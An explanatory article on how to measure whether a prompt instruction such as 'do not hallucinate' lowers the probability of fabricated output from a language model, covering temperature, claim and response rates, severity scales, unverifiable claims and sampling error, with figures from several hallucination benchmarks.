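# Measuring how much a prompt lowers the probability of fabricated output from a language model

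## Why fabrication is a matter of probability

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most of its output is fluent, but some is false and written in the same tone as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. Many users try to reduce it by adding a line such as "do not hallucinate" or "say so if you are unsure" to the prompt, the text they give the model. A few trials rarely show whether such a line works, because the same question can produce an invented answer on the first attempt and a correct one on the second. A prompt can still change how often invented answers appear, and a tester can measure that frequency.

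### Hallucination, fabrication, error and abstention

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that a language model generates. Its example is a chatbot that gave three different titles, all wrong, for the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher.

Fabrication is a kind of hallucination in which the output states something invented as fact, such as a made-up date or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. This does not include fiction, which *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, also excludes in its definition. An ordinary error misstates something real. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone. Edison and the telephone are both real, but the link between them is false. The survey classifies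 this as "factual contradiction" and lists "factual fabrication" separately, though it counts both as hallucination. An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know, such as "I don't know her date of birth."

Researchers distinguish fabrication from error in different ways. The judging instructions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) do not count a wrong name or date as fabrication if it merely contradicts an established fact. Under that wording, a birthday that a model made up is reclassified as a contradiction once somebody produces the birth certificate, but it remains a fabrication under the broader definition above.

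Repeating a question helps to distinguish some kinds of wrong answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random draws. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib under identical instructions sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. A misconception learned from bad training data tends to produce the same wrong answer each time. Confabulation does not match fabrication exactly, since a model can also name the same nonexistent book on every attempt.

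### Three chatbots and three birthdays

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-5 gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" on the New York Stock Exchange, though those initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot abstained or asked for context.

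Those three answers came from three different models, but a single model's answers can also vary. In an earlier trial, reported in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." It answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

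The trial cannot show whether the words "if you know" had any effect, because it has no comparison run without them. Three failures in a row also don't prove that the model fails every time. A model that invents a date on 60% of attempts will do so three times in a row about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216).

### How a response comes about

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

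p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens.

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. At T = 1, the probabilities follow directly from the model's scores. A lower T makes the most likely token even more likely, and as T approaches zero, the program picks that token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. A higher T makes the probabilities more equal.

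An example with invented figures shows how this affects fabrication. A user asks for the birth year of an obscure novelist. For simplicity, suppose one draw decides the whole response and the true year has practically no probability.

| Response | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" (invented) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "1934" (invented) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |
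| "1928" (invented) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Any invented year | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 |

The bottom row is the fabrication probability: the chance that one response to one question, under one fixed version of the instructions, contains a fabrication. Halving the temperature leaves it where it was, and greedy decoding raises it to certainty, because the likeliest single response happens to be an invented year. Had "I don't know" been the likeliest, greedy decoding would have brought the probability down to zero. A low temperature makes responses more uniform, and whether they are also more truthful depends on which response was in front. (Temperature zero has a further role as a choice in measurement.)

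Experiments with greedy decoding support this. In one, reported in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the open model LLaMA-3-8B answered 8,787 of 12,293 factual queries incorrectly. That total includes ordinary errors as well as fabrications. The paper also explains the spread in the table. When the model has only weak information about a person and must complete "The name of the father of [this person] is", the probability is spread over many possible names.

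Each token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the prompt, so changing an instruction changes the probabilities of all possible responses. No step looks up a stored answer that the instruction could switch on or off. Kalai and colleagues report a large effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of them wrongly when it received the question alone, and 76.7% wrongly with an added note that only fully correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess if unsure. The share of correct answers also rose, from 16.0% to 21.8%, but wrong answers accounted for nearly all of the drop in abstentions. Notes that state a penalty for wrong answers encourage abstention instead.

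Wording can matter even without such an explicit request. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of hallucination in computer code across 17 models, compared prompts in several framings. Hallucination rates differed by 21 percentage points between a documentation framing and two question framings, though the size of the effect is quite uncertain (95% interval 8 to 34 points). The ordering stayed the same after the researchers subtracted the average rate of each subcategory of prompt, which makes it less likely that one framing simply had harder topics.

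### Why error-free training data would not end it

Kalai and colleagues argue that training a language model only on true statements would not eliminate invented answers. Their argument concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant.

The proof goes through a simpler task, that of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any pretrained model can serve as such a sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then test the sorter on a mixture, half true statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

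generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them. The usual pretraining objective drives δ towards zero, since a model with a sizeable δ could improve its score by rescaling its probabilities. Spelling follows patterns, so the sorting error is small and so is the floor. A birthday that never occurs in the training text follows none. Nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 others, the sorter fails, and the floor is high.

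For arbitrary facts of this sort, the floor is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the text does not cover. A model that faithfully imitates the text will state dates for those people just as confidently, and nearly all of them will be wrong. Country capitals recur constantly in training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

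The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With s for the share of facts seen once, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If s = 0.20, |E| = 364, δ = 0 and N is 100 million (an invented figure), the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 0.18. If N is one million, the third term rises to 0.118 and the floor drops to about 0.08, so the rule "20% seen once, 20% wrong" holds only for very large collections.

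This is a lower bound, so models can do worse. Invented references have been a prominent form of hallucination, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places and few facts about them should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Abstention is a valid response in the theorem. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because its output does not resemble the text it should imitate. The bound therefore applies to pretrained models that are well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues write, "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", where "base" means pretrained. Post-training can move probability from invented dates to abstentions.

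### The argument over "don't hallucinate"

In September 2024, Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, published a short note titled *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* It considers whether a line in the prompt can further change the probability of fabrication. Goldberg at first thought the instruction was silly, but changed his mind on reflection. He argued that a model needs two things to follow such an instruction. It must have an internal signal that differs between retrieving a fact and improvising one, and training must have tied the words of the instruction to that signal. He thought fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse responses could easily achieve the second, provided that the first exists. To support the first, he pointed to studies in which researchers could tell from a model's inner layers whether a statement was false or a question unanswerable.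 He also mentioned that training could teach a model to sharpen its output distribution on request, which would reduce the number of unlucky draws, but only where the right answer is in the model's parameters.

He was guessing that developers of commercial models had trained on the phrase, and the note offers no measurements. Two months later, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provided stronger evidence for the internal signal. The researchers found patterns of activation in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond almost exclusively to names the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused nearly 100% of questions about unknown players, films, songs and cities. When they strengthened the "known" pattern, the model invented details about Wilson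 Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had otherwise declined to answer questions about. The patterns were found in the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training made use of an existing mechanism. The experiment did not test whether the words "don't hallucinate" affect that mechanism.

Cheang and colleagues found that the signal tracks whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the output is true. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is false, but it draws on a strong association between the two names, and internally it looks much like a correct answer. In LLaMA, detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors of this type and between 0.86 and 0.93 on answers with no such association behind them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers trained the model to refuse, it refused 82%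 of the unassociated cases and, in a separate training run, only 33% of the associated ones. An instruction that relies on the same signal would probably do more against invented details about obscure subjects than against familiar misconceptions.

The usual objection is that no instruction can supply knowledge the model lacks. A newsletter post for programmers, *Why your LLM makes mistakes even when you tell it not to*, says that prompts such as "You do not hallucinate. Make no mistakes" do nothing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that models imitate the statistics of human language and never check facts. One reader commenting on Goldberg's note called the request misguided, arguing that no rearrangement of symbols can reveal which possible world is the real one.

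The objection is right that asking for honesty cannot give a model the expansion of PGGB if it is not in the parameters. But the model can abstain without knowing the expansion, as long as "I don't know" becomes more probable when the fact is missing. Ferrando and colleagues showed that a model can contain a mechanism for this. Another of Goldberg's readers made the more modest claim that the instruction cannot be foolproof but could plausibly reduce certain kinds of error.

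The example of the invented novelist shows how both sides can be right. Suppose an added instruction raises the probability of "I don't know" from 0.30 to 0.45. The instruction gives the model no information about the true birth year, but it lowers the probability of fabrication from 0.70 to 0.55. Someone who asks the question three times with the instruction will still see at least one invented year in about 91% of cases, compared with 97% without it, and may well report that the instruction does nothing.

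## What is counted as one fabrication

Every response in the example of the invented novelist made a single statement. A longer answer may contain a dozen names, dates and references, some real and some invented, so anyone testing a prompt has to decide what to count. The claim rate is the share of claims or citations that are fabricated. The response rate is the share of responses with at least one fabrication, and the conversation rate is the share of conversations with at least one. The fabrication probability defined earlier applies to a whole response, so the claim rate is not an estimate of it.

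### From claims to responses

Suppose a response contains k claims, each with probability q of being a fabrication, and that the claims are independent, meaning that a fabrication in one makes a fabrication in another neither more nor less likely. One claim is clean with probability 1 − q. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, all k claims are clean with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one fabrication is therefore

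P = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

In a hypothetical example, a baseline prompt produces responses with ten claims each, and 5% of the claims are fabrications. Adding an instruction to be careful shortens the responses to four claims each, but 5% of the claims are still fabrications.

| | Baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 10 | 4 |
| Claim rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average fabrications per response | 0.5 | 0.2 |
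| Response rate | 40% | 19% |
| Conversation rate (three responses) | 79% | 46% |

A tester who counts responses would report that the instruction cut fabrication by more than half, while one who counts claims would report no effect. Both would be correct. Readers see fewer invented statements, but they would see equally few if they read only the first four claims of each baseline response. To show that the instruction does more than shorten responses, the tester would need to compare responses of equal length.

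The claim rate also depends on how finely the tester divides the text. "The novel came out in 1931 with a Leeds publisher and won a national prize" could be one claim or three. If it counts as one, a single invented detail makes the whole claim a fabrication, and the same formula applies to the details within the claim.

### When fabrications cluster

Claims in the same response are rarely independent. If a model invents a book, it will probably invent the publisher and the year as well. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from q and k only that the response rate lies between q and kq, capped at 100%. It equals q when the claims in each response are either all fabrications or all clean, and kq when no response contains more than one fabrication. For ten claims at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%.

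Clustering also changes how much shorter responses lower the response rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model fabricates half its claims on one question in ten and none on the others. The claim rate is still 5%. With ten claims per response, the response rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^10), or about 10%. With four claims, it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^4), or 9.4%. Cutting the claims from ten to four more than halved the response rate in the first example but makes almost no difference here.

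If claims are independent within each question but q varies between questions, putting the average q into the formula overstates the response rate. For any k above 1, (1 − q)^k is a convex function of q, so its average over several values of q is at least as high as its value at the average q. Directly counting the responses that contain a fabrication is safer. The formula is more useful for judging how much of an observed drop could come from shorter responses alone.

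### Missing sources and unsupported claims

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination in three-turn conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two responses, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. For every subject except coding, the researchers told the tested models to cite sources within the text. To limit costs, they used 100 opening questions for each of these subjects and sampled five claims from each response, so each model had at most 1,500 claims per subject.

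The judge that labeled the output was a language model that could search the web and read full documents. It checked whether the cited source existed and matched the citation, and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a response cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

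These checks also count errors that are not fabrications. A claim fails if its source supports only part of it, and the judge rejected a real physics article because the citation gave pages 637–644 instead of 637–645. But the count includes only claims with a citation, so it misses invented statements without one.

The newest models in the study date from December 2025. The table gives the results on research questions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the reasoning version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last row is the third row minus the first.

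| Share of claims (%) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source fails | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Content fails | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Either fails | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Only content fails | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that for Opus, content errors "fell much less" than source errors. That is true proportionally, since source errors dropped to less than a fifth of their former rate and content errors to about a third. But content errors fell more in percentage points, by 54.4 compared with 31.6 for source errors.

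The two error rates also overlap. Under the judging instructions that Fan and colleagues published, a claim whose source fails automatically fails on content too, because there is no verified source to compare it with. Web search can therefore lower the content error rate just by replacing invented references with real ones. The last row removes this overlap by counting only claims with a sound source but unsupported content. As a share of all claims, these fell by half for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's overall improvement came from better references. Among GPT-5.2's claims with a sound source, the share with unsupported content still fell from 66% to 49%, because many more claims had a sound source.

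Web search is a tool, so none of these figures measures the effect of an instruction. But an instruction to cite only real publications could produce the same pattern, and a tester who checked only whether the references exist would miss the remaining problem.

For coding, Fan and colleagues judged each response as a whole, because a function that looks nonexistent in isolation may be defined elsewhere in the same answer. A response fails if it contains even one invented package, installation command or function. With web search, GPT-5.2's failure rate fell from 32.2% to 15.8%, but Opus's rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. The benchmark's overall figure for Opus with search, 30.2%, averages this response rate with the claim rates for the other three subjects, so it is not the chance that a claim is wrong or that a response contains an error.

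Counting responses would also have made the gain on research questions look much smaller. The claim rate fell by nearly two thirds, from 84.0% to 29.6%. If each response contained five independent claims, the share of responses with at least one error would have fallen only from almost 100% to about 83%.

The benchmark consists of conversations, but its rates are averages over turns. If 25.7% of coding responses contain a hallucination, the share of three-turn conversations with at least one could be anywhere from 26% to 77%. If turns were independent, the share would be 59%, but the research conversations give one reason to doubt that they are. Of the 166 incorrect references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first responses with reasoning switched off, 34 reappeared in later turns. A tester has to decide whether a repeat counts as a new fabrication.

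The hallucination rate per claim can also fall while the number of hallucinated claims rises. On legal questions, Opus had a rate of 46.2% over 1,184 claims at low reasoning effort and 44.8% over 1,454 claims at high effort. The number of hallucinated claims rose from roughly 547 to 651 over the same number of responses. The true increase may be larger, since the researchers took no more than five claims from each response.

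*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) accounts for length by giving long answers two scores. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and "recall@32" increases with the number of supported claims, up to 32. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than Claude 3 Sonnet, 65.2% against 57.0%, but lower recall, 59.0% against 65.0%. Both models had a combined score of 58.5%, whereas precision alone would have put Haiku about eight points ahead.

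### How bad a fabrication is

A hedged guess and an elaborate invention each count as one fabrication, so some researchers also grade severity. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tone Matters* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They generated 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as a name badge with unreadable text, so any specific answer had to be invented.

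They tested three open models with five prompts of increasing intensity. For the badge, the first prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The second began "Please attempt to transcribe" and the third "Accurately transcribe". The fourth told the model it was "required to provide" the name, and the fifth demanded the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". People decided whether each response contained a hallucination, and GPT-4o-mini scored its severity on this scale:

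| Score | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declines to give the missing detail |
| 2 | Describes the scene in general terms, without the detail |
| 3 | Makes a partial or hedged guess |
| 4 | Confidently states one specific value |
| 5 | Gives an elaborate or structured invention |

Scores of 1 and 2 do not count as hallucination. The average severity therefore mixes three quantities: the fabrication rate p, the average score c of the clean responses, and the average score d of the fabricated ones:

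average = (1 − p) × c + p × d.

Four invented conditions with 100 responses each show how the average can mislead.

| Condition | Scores | Average severity | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 responses at 1, 40 at 5 | 2.6 | 40% |
| B | 20 at 1, 80 at 3 | 2.6 | 80% |
| C | 30 at 1, 70 at 3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| D | 60 at 2, 40 at 5 | 3.2 | 40% |

Conditions A and B have the same average severity, but B has twice as many fabrications. C has a slightly better average severity than A even though its fabrication rate is 30 percentage points higher. D looks much worse than A only because its clean responses describe the scene instead of declining. Since the average severity can range from 1 to 2 for clean responses (c) and from 3 to 5 for fabrications (d), an overall average of 2.6 can occur with any fabrication rate from 20% to 80%.

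In the experiment, Qwen2-VL-7B's average severity fell between the second and third prompts, but its hallucination rate did not fall until the fourth. Anyone looking only at severity would have concluded that asking for an accurate transcription reduced hallucination. In the other two models, both measures first fell at the same prompt, which was the third for Qwen3-VL-8B and the fifth for MiniCPM-V 2.6.

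Severity still matters, because a reader is more likely to discount "it seems to read approximately 3:13" than a flat "3:13". A tester can report the fabrication rate together with the average severity of only the fabricated outputs. Reporting the full distribution of scores is better, because averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the scale doesn't establish.

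The two measures also need the same threshold for what counts as a fabrication. Hong and colleagues' annotators passed responses that expressed appropriate uncertainty, but a score of 3 includes guesses that openly express uncertainty. The approximate clock reading could therefore pass on one measure and count as a mild hallucination on the other.

User ratings are further removed from a fabrication rate. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) asked 193 participants to rate chatbot output on ten items covering topics such as accuracy, sources and misleading presentation. The ratings were combined into a score from −1 to +1 for how reliable the output seemed. The researchers did not check whether any response was true, so a prompt could improve the score just by making the model sound more careful. They state that the score is not a hallucination rate.

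### Claims that nobody can verify

A tester may be unable to check a claim because the source is behind a paywall, the subject is too obscure, or the citation is too vague to identify a publication. The tester can leave such claims out, count them as fabrications, or report results under both rules.

Leaving out unverifiable claims works if they are fabricated about as often as the rest. That is doubtful, since obscure subjects leave few documents for either the model or the tester to draw on. Counting them as fabrications makes more sense for citations, because nobody can prove an article does not exist, and a thorough search that finds nothing is usually the best evidence available. But such a search can miss a real source. The judge built by Fan and colleagues rejected *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a real court decision, because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers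 online. A human annotator found the case and confirmed the citation.

Their judging instructions for legal questions use both approaches. A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge cannot find a source or cannot tell which source a citation means, but not if a technical problem blocks access to the page. The formula for the rate divides by "extracted and verifiable claims", which suggests that the researchers drop claims with blocked pages from the calculation. Their list of technical problems includes the 404 error, which a website returns when no page exists at an address. Both moved pages and web addresses made up by a model can produce this error, so the rule may excuse some fabrications.

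The number of unverifiable claims depends partly on how much of the sources the judge can read. SAFE, an older automatic checker, reads only short search-engine snippets. It rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the snippets lacked the relevant passage, while the judge with access to the full text accepted the claim. If unsupported claims count as fabrications, a checker with less access to sources produces a higher fabrication rate from the same responses.

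The choice matters most when an instruction changes how many claims are checkable. Suppose an added instruction makes a model vaguer, and a tester examines 100 claims with the instruction and 100 without it.

| | Baseline | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fabrications | 12 | 9 |
| Confirmed sound | 68 | 51 |
| Unverifiable | 20 | 40 |
| Rate, leaving out unverifiable claims | 15% | 15% |
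| Rate, counting them as fabrications | 32% | 49% |
| Rate, counting them as sound | 12% | 9% |

Depending on the rule, the instruction has no effect, does harm or helps a little. The last two rows give the limits for the true rates, which lie between 12% and 32% at baseline and between 9% and 49% with the instruction, so the data cannot show whether fabrication rose or fell. A tester who reports only the first rate hides this, so the number of unverifiable claims belongs next to any rate that leaves them out. It also helps to choose the rule before seeing the results.

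Another option is to ask questions to which any specific answer must be invented. The images with missing details work this way, as do Bang and colleagues' text questions about animals and products that do not exist. However, models may behave differently when the subject is real but obscure. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often when a paper or artwork was wholly fictitious, and hallucinated more often when it was real but little known. They suggest that a little-known item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A test that uses only nonexistent subjects could therefore underestimate how often a model fabricates details about obscure real ones.

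## The probability for one question and the rate over many

A test covers many questions, and a model may fabricate nearly always on some of them and almost never on others. Let p_i be the fabrication probability for question i under one prompting condition, meaning one fixed version of the instructions. The fabrication rate over N questions is the average:

R = (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_N) / N.

The rate R depends on the questions as well as on the model, the temperature and the instructions, so it is hard to interpret without a description of the question set.

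### Two models with the same rate

Two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions. The steady model has a fabrication probability of 0.2 on every question. The split model always fabricates on 20 questions and never on the other 80. Both have a fabrication rate of 20%.

The two models would be hard to tell apart after a single run through the questions, since the steady model would produce 20 fabrications, give or take 4, and the split model exactly 20, but further runs do separate them.

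| Share of questions with a fabrication | Steady model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| In one run | 20% | 20% |
| In both of two runs | 4% | 20% |
| In all of three runs | 0.8% | 20% |
| In at least one of three runs | 49% | 20% |

The second row estimates the average of p_i². Subtracting R² from that average gives the variance of p_i across questions, which is 0 for the steady model and 0.16 for the split one.

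Asking again helps with the steady model. Three attempts produce at least one response without a fabrication on 99.2% of questions, but on 49% of questions at least one response contains a fabrication, and the user has to work out which response to trust. With the split model, asking again never helps on the 20 bad questions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) treats repeated calls as independent draws from a fixed distribution and calculates how likely they are to include a correct answer. This calculation gives no guarantee on a question where the chance of a correct answer is zero. It also assumes that each attempt starts in a fresh conversation, because an earlier answer in the same conversation changes the probabilities for the next.

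Users can also compare two answers to the same question and trust them only if they agree. Suppose that clean answers always match and that the steady model never invents the same thing twice. Its two answers match on 64% of questions, and every matching answer is clean. If the split model repeats the same invention, its answers match on all 100 questions, and a fifth of the matching answers are fabrications. If it invents something new each time, as DeepSeek did with Kalai's birthday, its answers differ on all 20 questions where it fabricates, so users know not to trust them.

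The two models would also respond differently to an added instruction. Suppose it doubles the odds of a clean response (the chance of a clean response divided by the chance of a fabrication). For the steady model, the odds rise from 4 to 8, and the fabrication probability falls from 0.20 to 0.11 on every question. The split model's fabrications all come from the same 20 questions, where the odds of a clean response are zero. Doubling leaves those odds at zero, so its fabrication rate stays at 20%. But if those 20 questions happen to concern minor novelists, an instruction to decline questions about minor novelists could remove every fabrication and keep the other 80 answers, which no such instruction could do for the steady model.

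### How the probabilities spread in real models

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters tens of thousands of short factual questions, six times each. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two standard question sets.

| Correct answers out of six | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| One to five | 3.4% | 4.8% |
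| None | 30.6% | 64.4% |

The other two models had similar results, with at most 5.3% of questions in the middle row. These results look much more like the split model than the steady one. But the researchers counted every answer that differed from the reference, so the figures include ordinary errors. They also used greedy decoding for one answer and a temperature of 0.5 for the other five, which makes answers more uniform. Six runs can also miss an occasional failure. A question with a 5% chance of a wrong answer has about a 74% chance of being answered correctly all six times.

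The middle group was much larger in an experiment with an older OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, sampled six answers to each of about 367,000 questions at a temperature of 1. The model was right every time on 56.4% of questions, never right on 21.7%, and inconsistent on the remaining 21.9%. The inconsistent share rose to 35.1% when the researchers reworded the question for each attempt. The higher temperature probably accounts for some of the difference from Simhi and colleagues' results, but the models, questions and answer-matching rules also differed.

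### What one run at temperature 0 hides

Many testers set the temperature to 0 and run each question once so that others can repeat the result. If a question has only two possible responses, one fabricated answer and "I don't know", the model gives the more probable one at temperature 0. The table uses hypothetical figures to show how an added instruction might change the responses to two such questions.

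| | p_i at temperature 1, without and with the instruction | Response at temperature 0, without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.90, then 0.60 | Fabricated, then fabricated |
| Question B | 0.51, then 0.49 | Fabricated, then clean |

At temperature 1, the instruction removes a third of the fabrications on question A and almost none on question B. The test at temperature 0 shows no improvement on A and no fabrications remaining on B. Those results are correct for users of a product that runs at temperature 0, but misleading for a product that runs at a higher temperature.

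A large set of questions can reduce the problem. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an instruction lowers each by 0.02, about 2% of them will fall from just above 0.5 to just below it, and the test will correctly record a drop of 2 percentage points. But real probabilities seem to cluster near 0 and 1, where an instruction can change them considerably without moving any across 0.5.

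A test at temperature 0 can also understate the probability of fabrication. If the 70% chance of an invented year in the novelist example were spread evenly over seven different years, each with a 10% chance, "I don't know" would be the most probable response, at 30%, and the test would record no fabrication. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which the answer at temperature 0.1 was a hallucination but the samples at temperature 1 were correct.

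Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers from commercial models. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of legal questions about particular places, often got different answers to the same query from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It therefore asked each question ten times and evaluated only the most common answer. This makes the result more stable but brings back the threshold, since an invention that appears six times in ten counts the same as one that appears every time. The study also recorded how often the most common answer appeared, which preserves some of the lost information.

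The rule that greedy decoding produces the more probable response holds only when one token decides the response. In longer text, greedy decoding may not produce the most probable response. Suppose a response begins with "In" with probability 0.55 and with "I" with probability 0.45. "In" is followed by one of ten invented years, each about equally probable, and "I" is always followed by "don't know". Greedy decoding chooses "In" and then a year, which gives a response with a probability of only about 0.055, although "I don't know" has a probability of 0.45.

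Any particular answer of several paragraphs has only a tiny probability. An instruction can change one early word of the greedy answer, and the text that follows can then differ and contain more or fewer fabrications. The difference between the greedy answers with and without the instruction is therefore weak evidence of how the instruction changes the average number of fabrications over all the answers the model might have given.

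### Estimating the probability for one question

The most direct way to estimate p_i is to ask the question n times in fresh conversations and divide the number of fabricated responses by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

√(p_i(1 − p_i)/n).

About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value if n is large enough and p_i is not too close to 0 or 1.

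| True p_i | Standard error, 10 samples | Standard error, 100 samples | Chance of no fabrication in 10 samples | Chance of no fabrication in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 11% | practically 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 82% | 13% |

Ten samples are enough to distinguish a question on which the model nearly always fabricates from one on which it rarely does, but not to reliably distinguish a fabrication probability of 0.5 from one of 0.3. Halving the error in the estimate takes four times as many samples, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

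When no fabrication appears, the estimate is zero and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. It is better to report the largest p_i that would still produce no fabrications at least 5% of the time. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 26% after ten clean responses and 3% after a hundred. A tester who wants only the rate over many questions needs fewer samples of each, a trade-off that matters when comparing two prompts.

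For short answers, a tester with access to token probabilities can avoid sampling. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "1931" gives the exact probability of that answer at temperature 1. But p_i is the total for all invented answers in all wordings, which nobody can list in full, so the tester can only calculate limits. If the listed invented answers add up to 0.55 and the listed clean ones (the true year, "I don't know", "I'm not sure") add up to 0.30, then p_i lies between 0.55 and 0.70, because the remaining 0.15 belongs to unlisted responses.

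Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced the same choice in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how likely a query was to produce harmful instructions. A single pass through the model gave them the probability of one exact sentence, which excluded the same instructions in a different word order. Sampling many responses came closer to measuring what they wanted but took much more compute. The single-pass method is even harder to use with models that write out their reasoning before answering. The probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to sample the reasoning anyway.

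### Outputs too rare to sample

If a good prompt lowers p_i to one in 10,000, a hundred samples will almost certainly contain no fabrication. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an output's probability is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no instance of it, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. A small probability can still matter at scale. A thousand independent responses, each with a 0.1% probability of fabrication, have a 63% chance of including at least one fabrication.

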